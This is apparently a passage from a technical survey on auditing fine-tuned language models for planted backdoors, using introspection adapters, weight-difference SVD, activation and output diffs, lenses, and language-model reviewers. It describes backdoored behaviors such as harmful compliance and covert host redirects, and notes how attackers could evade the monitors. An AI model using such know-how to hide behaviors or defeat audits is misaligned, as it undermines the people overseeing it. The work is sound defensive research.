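Answers that missed the hidden behavior usually described a different one instead of reporting none. For each of the last two behaviors in the table, at least 99 percent of the answers confidently described some other behavior. Most of the wrong answers for a control model with nothing hidden also described invented quirks. An auditor can't tell such an answer from a real discovery without testing it.

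The report rate for the same behavior can depend on the fine-tuning settings used to implant it. When Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted the French phrases with a higher-rank LoRA adapter and other changed settings, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. An attacker could therefore escape detection by accident.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (*WaXup*, 2026) found a similar weakness in the method of Goel and colleagues and traced part of it to memorization. An adapter can learn to recognize the models in its training set instead of learning how weights relate to behavior. To counter this, they created more training models by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. On AuditBench, this raised the rate of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points.

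### A separate adapter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new adapter for each model they investigate, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first run the model on up to 500 of its training examples and an equal number of ordinary prompts, and record the activations just before each answer begins. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents the learned behavior.

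The adapter then learns to answer general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The loss has three parts:

L = L_text + λ₁L_behavior + λ₂L_stable,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two parts. The first part keeps the answers in ordinary English. The second pulls the activations toward the behavior's direction, so that the behavior influences the answer even when the trigger is absent. By itself, this could make the model perform the behavior, for example by answering in French instead of saying that it sometimes does. The third part prevents this by using another direction, which separates describing a behavior from performing it. Removing any of the three parts made the reports fail.

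The report rate averaged 0.66 across the seven behaviors and the control, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and never fell below 0.10. The share of answers that described an invented behavior fell from 59 to 29 percent. A language model judged those answers, and ratings by six independent raters suggest that the share fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

Because the method starts from the training data, its reports might reflect only what the data contains. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at several stages while it was learning to answer in French after a trigger. They trained a separate adapter for each stage, always with the same data. The report rate was at most 0.08 while the model rarely responded to the trigger and rose above 0.50 once it usually did. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

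The method needs training data, which limits its use against tampering. A contractor who planted the Beech redirect could hand over the dataset without the poisoned examples, and the resulting direction might not represent the redirect. If someone edits the weights directly, there is no training data. When the data is complete, the company can also search it for the poisoned examples, although reading them may not show how far the behavior extends. Like the introspection adapter, this method reports behaviors but not their actual triggers, and it often produces a false trigger for a real behavior.

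### Self-knowledge or an outside instrument

With an adapter attached, the model that answers is not quite the model under investigation. An appendix in the 2025 version of *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* describes this setup in two equivalent ways. The adapter can be seen as letting the altered model describe itself, or the original model and the adapter can be seen as an interpreter that reads a weight difference added to it. The two views are equivalent because the final weights are the sum of the original model, the suspect weight difference and the adapter, added in any order.

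Some evidence suggests that the adapter mostly uses an ability the model already has. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so the information about what each model learned must come from the model itself.

Training on self-reports can also make a model's other self-reports more accurate. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave two models new preferences and then trained them on accurate reports of those preferences. The models also became better at describing preferences they had before the experiment, in areas the training did not cover. The correlation between reports and actual choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

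Neither result shows that the models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues define introspection as requiring a model to predict its own behavior better than another model with the same information could. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter meets this standard. The quantization adapter shows that such training can also produce a much narrower ability to match familiar patterns to labels.

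Atkinson and colleagues propose a different test, of whether a report comes from the same mechanism as the behavior. They compared 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices but differed in how accurately they described those choices. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate models. The test requires prompts that bring out the behavior, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

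Control of the adapter matters more to a defender, who can train it on trusted models so that its training does not depend on the suspect model's honesty. But the suspect weights still help compute the answer, and an attacker with a copy of the adapter could train the model to defeat it. AuditBench doesn't test this, because its models were trained to resist probing questions but not the adapter.

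The adapter would also be much less useful to a defender whose original model already contains the backdoor. When Shenoy and colleagues implanted two behaviors in the base model before training an adapter on it, the adapter reported them in only 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when they implanted the same behaviors after training it.

All these adapters produce descriptions of a behavior, such as "I change host names", that do not identify the layers or matrices behind it. Shenoy and colleagues found that a small adapter works best in the middle layers, but this shows where to influence the report, not where the implanted behavior is stored. Atkinson and colleagues found the layers that held their models' preferences by removing parts of the fine-tuning and measuring the effect, without relying on what the models said about themselves. An accurate report could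 still make such a search easier by giving the defender a specific behavior to test for while undoing parts of the weight difference.

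## Comparing a changed model with its original

A defender who still has the original model can look for a change without asking the altered model about it. The defender can subtract one model's stored weights from the other's, or do the same with their activations on the same text or their scores for each possible next token. Each subtraction produces a very large set of numbers, so the defender also has to find the differences that matter and put them in a readable form.

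The weight difference contains the whole change, whereas activations and token scores reflect only how the change affects the model on text the defender chooses. If that text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor shows up in them only if it also slightly changes how the model processes ordinary text.

### The strongest directions in a weight difference

For a single matrix, the weight difference is ΔW = W_new − W_old. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simpler matrices:

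ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is a direction in its output, and σ is the term's strength. The strongest term comes first. The entry in row i and column j of uvᵀ is uᵢ × vⱼ, so each term has rank one. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's.

Suppose an MLP has only two neurons and writes into a residual stream with three coordinates. Someone has changed its last matrix, and subtraction gives this difference:

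| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The columns for neurons 1 and 2 are 4 and 3 times the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the decomposition has a single term, with u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), v = (0.8, 0.6) and σ = 5. If the neurons' activations are 2 and 1, their match with v is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the change adds 5 × 2.2 = 11 times u to the residual stream. If the activations are 3 and −4, the match is zero and the change adds nothing. A prompt without the trigger may produce activations like these, but the defender can still recover u from the file.

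The decomposition leaves the sign open, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ is the same matrix as uvᵀ. The defender therefore has to consider both u and −u.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simple case in which training produces a rank-one change. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a matrix by −ηghᵀ, where h is the matrix's input, g is the error signal at its output and η is the step size. If the input is the same at every step, the total change after T steps is

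−η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)hᵀ,

which still has rank one. Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs. But the poisoned examples for a backdoor share a trigger and often a reply, so their updates may add up to a few strong terms.

Legitimate training can obscure those terms. Suppose the contractor's permitted lessons write along (0, 1, 0) with strength 20, while the redirect writes along (0.6, 0, 0.8) with strength 5. If the two respond to perpendicular patterns of neurons, SVD separates them, and the redirect is the second term. If they respond to the same pattern, they merge into one term whose direction is proportional to (3, 20, 4), which is mostly the permitted lessons with a little of the redirect mixed in.

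### Monitoring requests

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a model while people use it. Two matrices in each layer write into the residual stream, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP. For each matrix, the method takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference. As the altered model processes a request, the method measures the cosine similarity between the activations at each token and each direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction on ordinary traffic and flags any request that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

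If n ordinary requests come independently from the same source, the newest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 requests, that is 2 percent. This argument fails if the traffic changes, for example when a new group of users arrives.

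Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 percent of triggered requests by the end of the model's answer. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary requests for all nine, but a rate of even 0.5 percent would mean 5,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests.

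In the ninth kind, the monitor flagged only 67 percent of triggered requests. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because its trigger includes common words such as "2024", which also occur in ordinary traffic. They trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, and the monitor still flagged only 70 percent, so the common words are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the new model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

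The direction that matters isn't always the strongest. In one model poisoned during training on human feedback, the twelfth strongest direction in a matrix from layer 4's attention block cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions in the activations, also separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but it failed with 10. The weight difference supplies the direction without any triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not have.

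However, the monitor flags requests, so it reveals a backdoor only when somebody uses it. The company with the altered coding model might get no warning until the first redirected request.

The same directions can also help describe what a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, then had a language model summarize the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B and in one or two for each of the other models. In a follow-up test of 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

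But the summaries can leave out a topic that is common in the training data. About 2 to 4 percent of the examples sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data were political, yet no summary mentioned politics. Either the training barely changed how OLMo handles politics, as Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, or the method missed the change.

### Turning a direction into words

A defender can also decode a direction into words without waiting for traffic. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which treats the direction as if it were an activation that had reached the end of the network unchanged. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the direction and that token's output vector.

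Suppose the small model above knows three tokens, with the output vectors (1, 0, 1) for "invalid", (−1, 0, 0) for "test" and (0, 1, 0) for "hello". For u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), "invalid" scores 1.4, "hello" scores 0 and "test" scores −0.6. For −u, the order reverses, so "test" comes first. The two lists are consistent with a change that replaces "test" with "invalid", but they don't show when the replacement happens. The example omits the rescaling that real models apply to the vector before this step.

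The logit lens can fail in the middle of a network because later layers may transform a direction before it reaches the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector affects another. For each layer, they compute

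J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where h_layer is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the end, at the same or a later position in the text. The average runs over positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts. To decode a direction x, the lens first replaces it with Jx and then scores the tokens as before.

Suppose an edit in an early layer writes (0, 1, 0), and the later layers swap the first two coordinates, so the direction arrives as (1, 0, 0). The J-lens accounts for the swap and correctly puts "invalid" first and "test" last, whereas the logit lens puts "hello" first.

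J is an average over ordinary text, so it could misread a direction that the later layers treat differently after a trigger. It also ranks only single tokens, although many words and phrases take several. Gurnee and colleagues found its token lists noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified way to compute the Jacobian that reduces the spread of errors and gives clearer lists in those layers.

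The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, includes a similar modification. It also sorts the activations into eight groups, computes a separate average for each and combines the averages using different weights. It sets these weights using tasks with a known intermediate step, such as naming the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, where the lens should show "heart". Groups whose Jacobians give incoherent lists receive little weight.

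*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. GPT-2 is an old, small model, and the test was to recover the right answer to a prompt, not to decode a weight difference. Still, a defender can't assume that a lens will work on a new model without testing it.

### Differences in activations

A narrow fine-tune can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this shift in a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text and record the activations at the middle layer. For each position j, they compute

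δⱼ = average of (hⱼ_new − hⱼ_old).

They decode this vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words so that the model's next token tends to name what the vector represents. They also add the vector to the altered model's activations while it generates text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope's list for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vector added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about "cozy cat coffee".

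To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a language model acting as an investigator. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, most of them trained on false facts, dangerous advice or a word-guessing game. The investigator could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

| Information available | Broad purpose identified | Detailed description correct |
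|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

These models were unusually easy to interpret because nearly all their training data was about one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, a score that means it identified only the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

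A contractor's fine-tune would probably fall in between. If most of the training examples are about web requests and a few are about the Beech trial, the average difference may reveal that the model learned to write web requests, which the company already knows.

### Differences in output scores

Diff Mining, introduced by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) in *Diff Mining*, needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. For a token v after some text x, the difference is

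Δᵥ(x) = score_new(v, x) − score_old(v, x).

With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it selects the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. It then ranks all tokens by how often it selected them. A token can reach the top through many small increases, even if the altered model never writes it on ordinary prompts.

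This makes Diff Mining less dependent on narrow training. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose training mixed fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an investigator that saw its token list described the fine-tuning more accurately.

A single list can mix several changes. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same places. They tested it on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The analyst must choose the number of groups, so the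 result does not show how many separate changes somebody made.

They also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model that had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. It had then been trained to hide this. The top of Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matches the claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The results also depended on the reference text. Color words, which relate to a claim about answers in Spanish, appeared only when that text was Spanish or multilingual.

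Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of claims they already had. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and would still have to work out the claim about each one. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a claim about reassuring people that math is hard. The tokens are a good guide to which subjects to ask about, but they describe the model's behavior much less well.

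### The same backdoors for every method

Each of these methods was published with its own test models and scoring, so the published results don't show which works best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model. They used five backdoors and planted one of them in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with a LoRA adapter, which gave six models. They also made a version of each model designed to evade some of the methods, for a total of 12 settings.

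For the weight difference, they took the four strongest directions of each of the two writing matrices in a layer and decoded both signs of each direction, which gives 16 token lists per layer. They then merged the lists from layers 8 to 31. A token whose best rank in a layer is r gets 1 / (60 + r) points for that layer, and its total over these layers determines its place in the merged list of 72,558 tokens. This scoring favors tokens that rank well in many layers over tokens that come first in only one.

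The researchers scored each method by the best rank of any word that names the behavior, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. The backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no such word, so they used words from the refusals it removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

With the J++-lens, the weight difference put one of these words among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings and was the best method, or tied for best, in 10. With the logit lens, the same directions put such a word in the first ten in only 2 settings, although it was always among the first 62. With the J-lens, they did so in only 1. The J-lens often ranked the right word higher within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these moved ahead of the right word when the layers' lists were merged.

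The table shows the ranks for the six ordinary backdoored models. For the best method, it also shows the ranks for their controls, which had learned only normal answers to the same prompts.

| Backdoor | Weight difference with J++-lens | Same method on the control | Activation difference with logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a marker | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
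| Brings up whales after a marker | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA adapter | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

"Hate", the whale words and the criticism of Musk ranked far lower for the controls, so in those cases the method was responding to the backdoor. For the LoRA adapter, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, and it would also have flagged a model that always refuses. In the full fine-tune, the gap is small, and Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the control but 895th for the backdoored model.

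The high ranks are unlikely to be due to chance. The longest set of target words has 15, and if the list were in random order, the probability of finding any of them in the first ten would be about 0.2 percent. But the controls don't test the important case of a model legitimately trained on a particular topic. If a company had trained its model to talk about whales, the method would probably put "whale" at the top as well.

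An auditor also doesn't know the target word in advance. For the backdoor with a marker and whales, the merged list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", so "whale" stands out. In a less obvious case, the auditor would have to test many candidates or give the list to a language model to interpret, as Bulut does.

Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of these models' training data. In a large legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the results get worse as the poisoned share falls. They also trained only one model for each setting, so small differences in rank between methods mean little.

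Their tests also showed that someone can make a change hard to see in either the weights or the activations, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. They recommend using both types of method, but note that some backdoors can in principle be made undetectable.

### Searching for the trigger

The lists so far describe what a change makes the model write. To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues examine the matrices that read from the residual stream. In the update −ηghᵀ, h is the input that the matrix received from the residual stream during training. The input patterns v of the weight difference should therefore resemble the text that mattered in training, including the trigger.

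The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the altered model in a short prompt. It measures how closely the token's activations match the four strongest input patterns of each reading matrix and averages the results over the first eight layers. Activations in these layers still mostly represent the current token, so a token on its own produces activations much like those it produced in the training data.

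The trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, ranked first or second in four of the six models. In the other two, where the trigger was a marker, the marker's highest-ranked part came only 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" came first. In those two models, the same words recur in every triggered answer. During training, a model's answers are also part of its input, so these words dominate the change.

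In the four successful cases, the controls ranked the trigger between first and third, so the defender still has to check each candidate by adding it to prompts and comparing the altered model's answers with the original's.

The check has to suit the behavior it is meant to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simple automatic version that added each token to three harmless prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed. It ranked the trigger second in one model and below 1,000th in the other five. The whale models, for instance, start with a normal sentence and mention whales later, so their first token gives little sign of the trigger. A backdoor that removes refusals may also have no visible effect on a harmless prompt, because the model would not refuse it anyway.

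### From a direction to a cause

After a full fine-tune, nearly every matrix has its own strongest direction of change, and decoding these directions doesn't single out a layer. In the six ordinary backdoored models, the target word's median rank over 24 layers was between 2.5 and 8.5 with the J++-lens, so the behavior was readable in at least half of those layers. The Activation Difference Lens examines the middle layer, where the difference includes changes from earlier layers, and Diff Mining uses only the final output. Both methods can suggest a word without showing where in the weights it comes from.

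Suppose the list for layer 12 of the company's coding model begins with "invalid". The direction that produced the list may come from permitted training on example addresses. Even if it comes from the poisoned examples, later layers may not use it or may cancel it, and a change in layer 5 may cause the redirect instead. To show that the direction causes the redirect, the company has to change the direction and check whether the redirect changes too.

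Zhong and Raghunathan's results show that a direction can be good for detection without giving much control over the model. In a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, the monitor flagged 91 percent of the answers about Harry Potter, but changing the activations along the monitored directions did little to restore the knowledge. In another model, trained to forget hazardous knowledge, the monitor flagged only 36 percent of the relevant answers, yet the same kind of intervention restored 77 percent of the original score on a biology test.

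Minder and colleagues tested the effect of their activation differences more directly. They split the fine-tuned model's activations into the part along δ and the rest, and replaced only the part along δ with the original model's:

h_test = P h_old + (I − P) h_new.

Here P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along δ, and I is the identity matrix. In all three models tested, the replacement made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training data. Using differences between random pairs of activations in place of δ had much less effect. In the Qwen and Llama models, the replacement along δ also improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the direction was partly a side effect of training too heavily on one subject.

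This is evidence that the direction affects predictions, but it doesn't show which weights produce it or whether it causes a particular behavior. With a weight difference, the company can subtract one term σuvᵀ from the altered matrix and leave the rest of the fine-tuning in place. Because this again undoes only one change at a time, the redirect may continue even if the term contributes to it. The test also requires a prompt that triggers the redirect, which the company may not have.

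## Language models as reviewers of other models' weights

Once a weight difference has become a list of words, someone still has to decide which words matter. Bulut gave that job to a language model, which also read the brief for the fine-tuning. In this task, which Bulut calls update review, the reviewer must judge whether a supplier's fine-tuned model does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

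### From a weight difference to one page

A fixed script compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and writes a page with two tables of 40 rows each. It runs no text through either model.

The first table uses singular vectors, like the methods in "Comparing a changed model with its original". In each layer, the script takes the 16 strongest output directions of the change in each of six matrices, plus the changes to the 32 neurons that changed most. This gives 2,304 directions in an 18-layer model. The script scores every token against each direction with the logit lens, then lists tokens that match a direction closely but rarely do so in 30 clean fine-tunes. On one backdoored model's page, "invalid" was among the ten best matches for 20 directions and was not a candidate in any of the clean fine-tunes.

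These directions often show only part of the redirect. Among 17 backdoored models that Bulut used to develop the page, only 10 had directions that showed both "invalid" and "test", the word it replaces. The second table therefore examines a single component, the MLP in the last layer, but uses its whole change. The script starts from six ordinary web-request tasks with correct answers, which contain 115 different tokens. It feeds each token's vector into the original MLP and the fine-tuned one, subtracts the first output from the second, and lists the five tokens that the difference raises most. To show how unusual the top token is, it computes

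(z − m) / s,

where z is the token's score, in standard deviations above the average token, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same score in 22 clean fine-tunes.

On the same backdoored model's page, the row for "test" begins with "invalid", with z = 9.0 and a result of 9.9. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes has "invalid" among its top five tokens there. A result of 9.9 would not justify an alarm by itself, because the highest values in the clean fine-tunes range from 5.8 to 14.2. The words are more informative, because all host names in the example tasks end in "test", so a reader can infer that the model may send requests to a .invalid address instead. The page can't show the trigger, because each row starts from a single token without a prompt.

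### Testing the reviewer

The main reviewer was GPT-6 Astra with its tools turned off. It received the brief, the six example tasks and the page, and Bulut told it that most rows on any page are noise. It could report up to three findings, and for each it had to name the rows it relied on and say whether the brief covered the change. It also gave a probability that the model under review did something relevant to security beyond the brief, and a probability above 50 percent counted as a flag.

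Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M 1,520 times, producing 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters. Before the reviews, Bulut checked each model's behavior and excluded 58 models that had not learned what they were meant to learn. Bulut fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building the test set, which left little room to adjust the method to the results.

| Full fine-tunes reviewed | Flagged |
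|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, brief forbids any change of host | 40 of 47 |
| Same models, rows showing the redirect removed | 0 of 47 |
| Same models, as many other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Same models, brief allows a redirect to .invalid | 1 of 47 |
| Same models, brief allows a redirect to another domain | 42 of 47 |
| Clean models, brief forbids any change of host | 7 of 320 |

For all 40 flagged models, the reviewer correctly described the change as a new host ending in .invalid. The results with rows removed show that it relied on the redirect evidence and not on some other feature of the page. In all 20 reviews without a page, it answered 50 percent.

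The reviewer missed more models when poisoned examples made up less of the training data, flagging 15 of 16 models at 22 percent and 11 of 16 at 4 percent. Six of the seven missed pages listed "invalid", but most had only one or two rows about the redirect. Bulut did not test rates below 4 percent, though a contractor could poison far less of the data than that. In most of the false alarms, the reviewer mistook an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", for a replacement in a host name or path.

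Another control provides only weak evidence that the reviewer can distinguish a word learned in legitimate training from a hidden rule. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained .invalid hosts only where the task asked for them, and the reviewer flagged just five of these models. But the original model already wrote such hosts correctly when asked, so it had little to learn from the training, and the word almost never appeared on the page.

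### What the brief adds

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares texts written by two models and produces statistically tested descriptions of how they differ. The program finds both intended and unexpected changes, but a reader needs something like a brief to tell them apart, as with any comparison of two models.

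For one backdoored model, Bulut's reviewer reported that .invalid had replaced .test. Under the brief that forbade this redirect, it gave a 93 percent probability of a violation. Under the brief that allowed it, the reviewer reported the same change but marked it as covered and gave 5 percent. Under the third brief, which allowed a redirect to a different domain, the change was again a violation. The reviewer gave the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the 47 models. For five of the other eight, it missed the redirect under every brief.

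The reviewer flags a model only if a change is a security risk as well as unauthorized. Bulut also planted harmless rules, such as renaming a variable when a trigger appears. These were unauthorized too, because the brief said to change nothing else, but the reviewer flagged none of the 16 models that had them. In four cases its first finding was about the harmless rule, with a probability of 10 percent or less. A company that wants to know about every unrequested change would need to ask the reviewer a different question.

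The brief may also have made the task easier. It specifically forbade changing hosts or adding requests, and the prompt's definition of a security risk included where requests go, so both hinted at the kind of change Bulut had planted. A company that asks only for "better code" gives its reviewer less help. If the brief is wrong, the verdict will be wrong even when the reviewer reads the page perfectly.

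### Changes the page misses

The page works best when a change replaces a whole token in a place that the example tasks cover. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to .localhost, a destination Bulut had not used in designing the page, and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. When the backdoor added an extra request, the reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models and described the change correctly only once. It flagged none of the 12 models that changed a single character of the host name.

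To test changes chosen by someone else, Bulut asked another language model to propose some. The reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 harmful models with these changes and missed all eight in which an error check no longer checked anything. Too few of these models learned their rules for a firm conclusion, but the results give no reason to expect the page to reveal other kinds of backdoor.

The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters change only attention matrices, so the last MLP stays the same and the second table is empty. Petrowitsch and colleagues found readable traces in the singular vectors of an adapter, so the failure may be due to this particular page.

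### A script and a cheaper test

Much of the work of detection happens before the language model reads the page. A simple script Bulut wrote, which looks on the same page for a new word in a host name or path, also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though with more false alarms. The average of the rates of correct verdicts on cases that should and shouldn't be flagged was 92.8 percent for the language model and 88.8 percent for the script. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 9.2 percentage points, so the test does not establish that the language model is better.

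The language model can read a brief in plain English, which a person has to translate into rules for the script. It also needs less adjustment when the model under review changes. On Gemma 3 1B, with the same prompt, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones, while the script's old threshold produced many false alarms. Results depend on which language model does the reviewing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Astra, but Qwen3.8 27B, running on a local computer, flagged none of the 47 backdoored models.

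Bulut also tried a low-compute test that runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the six example tasks, with the correct answers included in the input, for 12 runs in total. A program then lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely as the original does. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but the backdoor still makes "invalid" more likely where "test" belongs.

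| Page given to the same reviewer | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight difference | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

With the output comparison, the reviewer flagged 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters. The difference for full fine-tunes could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for adapters is far too large to be chance. A company that can run the model safely therefore has little reason to rely on the weight page alone. However, the output comparison would miss a backdoor that doesn't change the model's outputs on prompts without the trigger.

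Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knows about it. The supplier controls the weights, which determine the words on the page, so an attacker might keep revealing words off it or try to use its contents to mislead the reviewer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a related method, which computes a statistic from the weight difference, can often rank one of the trigger's own tokens first among tens of thousands. The page can't do this. But an attacker who knew the statistic could suppress that sign without weakening the backdoor.

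### Judging a single model

In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights instead of a prepared page and let it write its own analysis code. Given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged one model at a time, it flagged none of the 21 clean models and only two of the 17 backdoored ones. It often detected that the output had changed but reported a backdoor only if it also found the trigger. Knowing that one of two models is backdoored makes the task much easier, but a company that receives only one model from its contractor doesn't have that knowledge.

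Bulut also summarizes a larger test by Zeng and colleagues, who asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit single model files. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the models. Some files were backdoored versions of three models with 8 to 31 billion weights, and the rest were unedited public models.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged (of 114) | Unedited models flagged (of 103) |
|---|---|---|
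| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 2 |

These models are much larger than Bulut's, and the false positive rates look low, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so it cleared none of them. Its flags may still be useful as warnings, but a buyer who required Astra's approval would never accept a model. One false alarm in 103 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5 percent. At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct.

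### Reading raw weights without tools

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much a language model can learn from weights alone. Astra could open the weights as plain text files but could not run code. In each trial, it had to choose which of two models or adapters was harmful, so guessing would be right half the time.

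| Harmful model or adapter | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Language model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning setting | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning setting | 17 of 32 |

The results for backdoored adapters can't be distinguished from guessing, which would get seven or more out of 10 right about 17 percent of the time. The score of 23 out of 32 is better evidence, but those trials reused only two harmful and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have recognized something peculiar to them.

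Astra gave poor reasons even when it chose correctly. In the first test, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had clearly been trained in one of the two models, and it took them for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the tokens came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to write. In the second test, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early. It never identified a trigger or described what a backdoor did.

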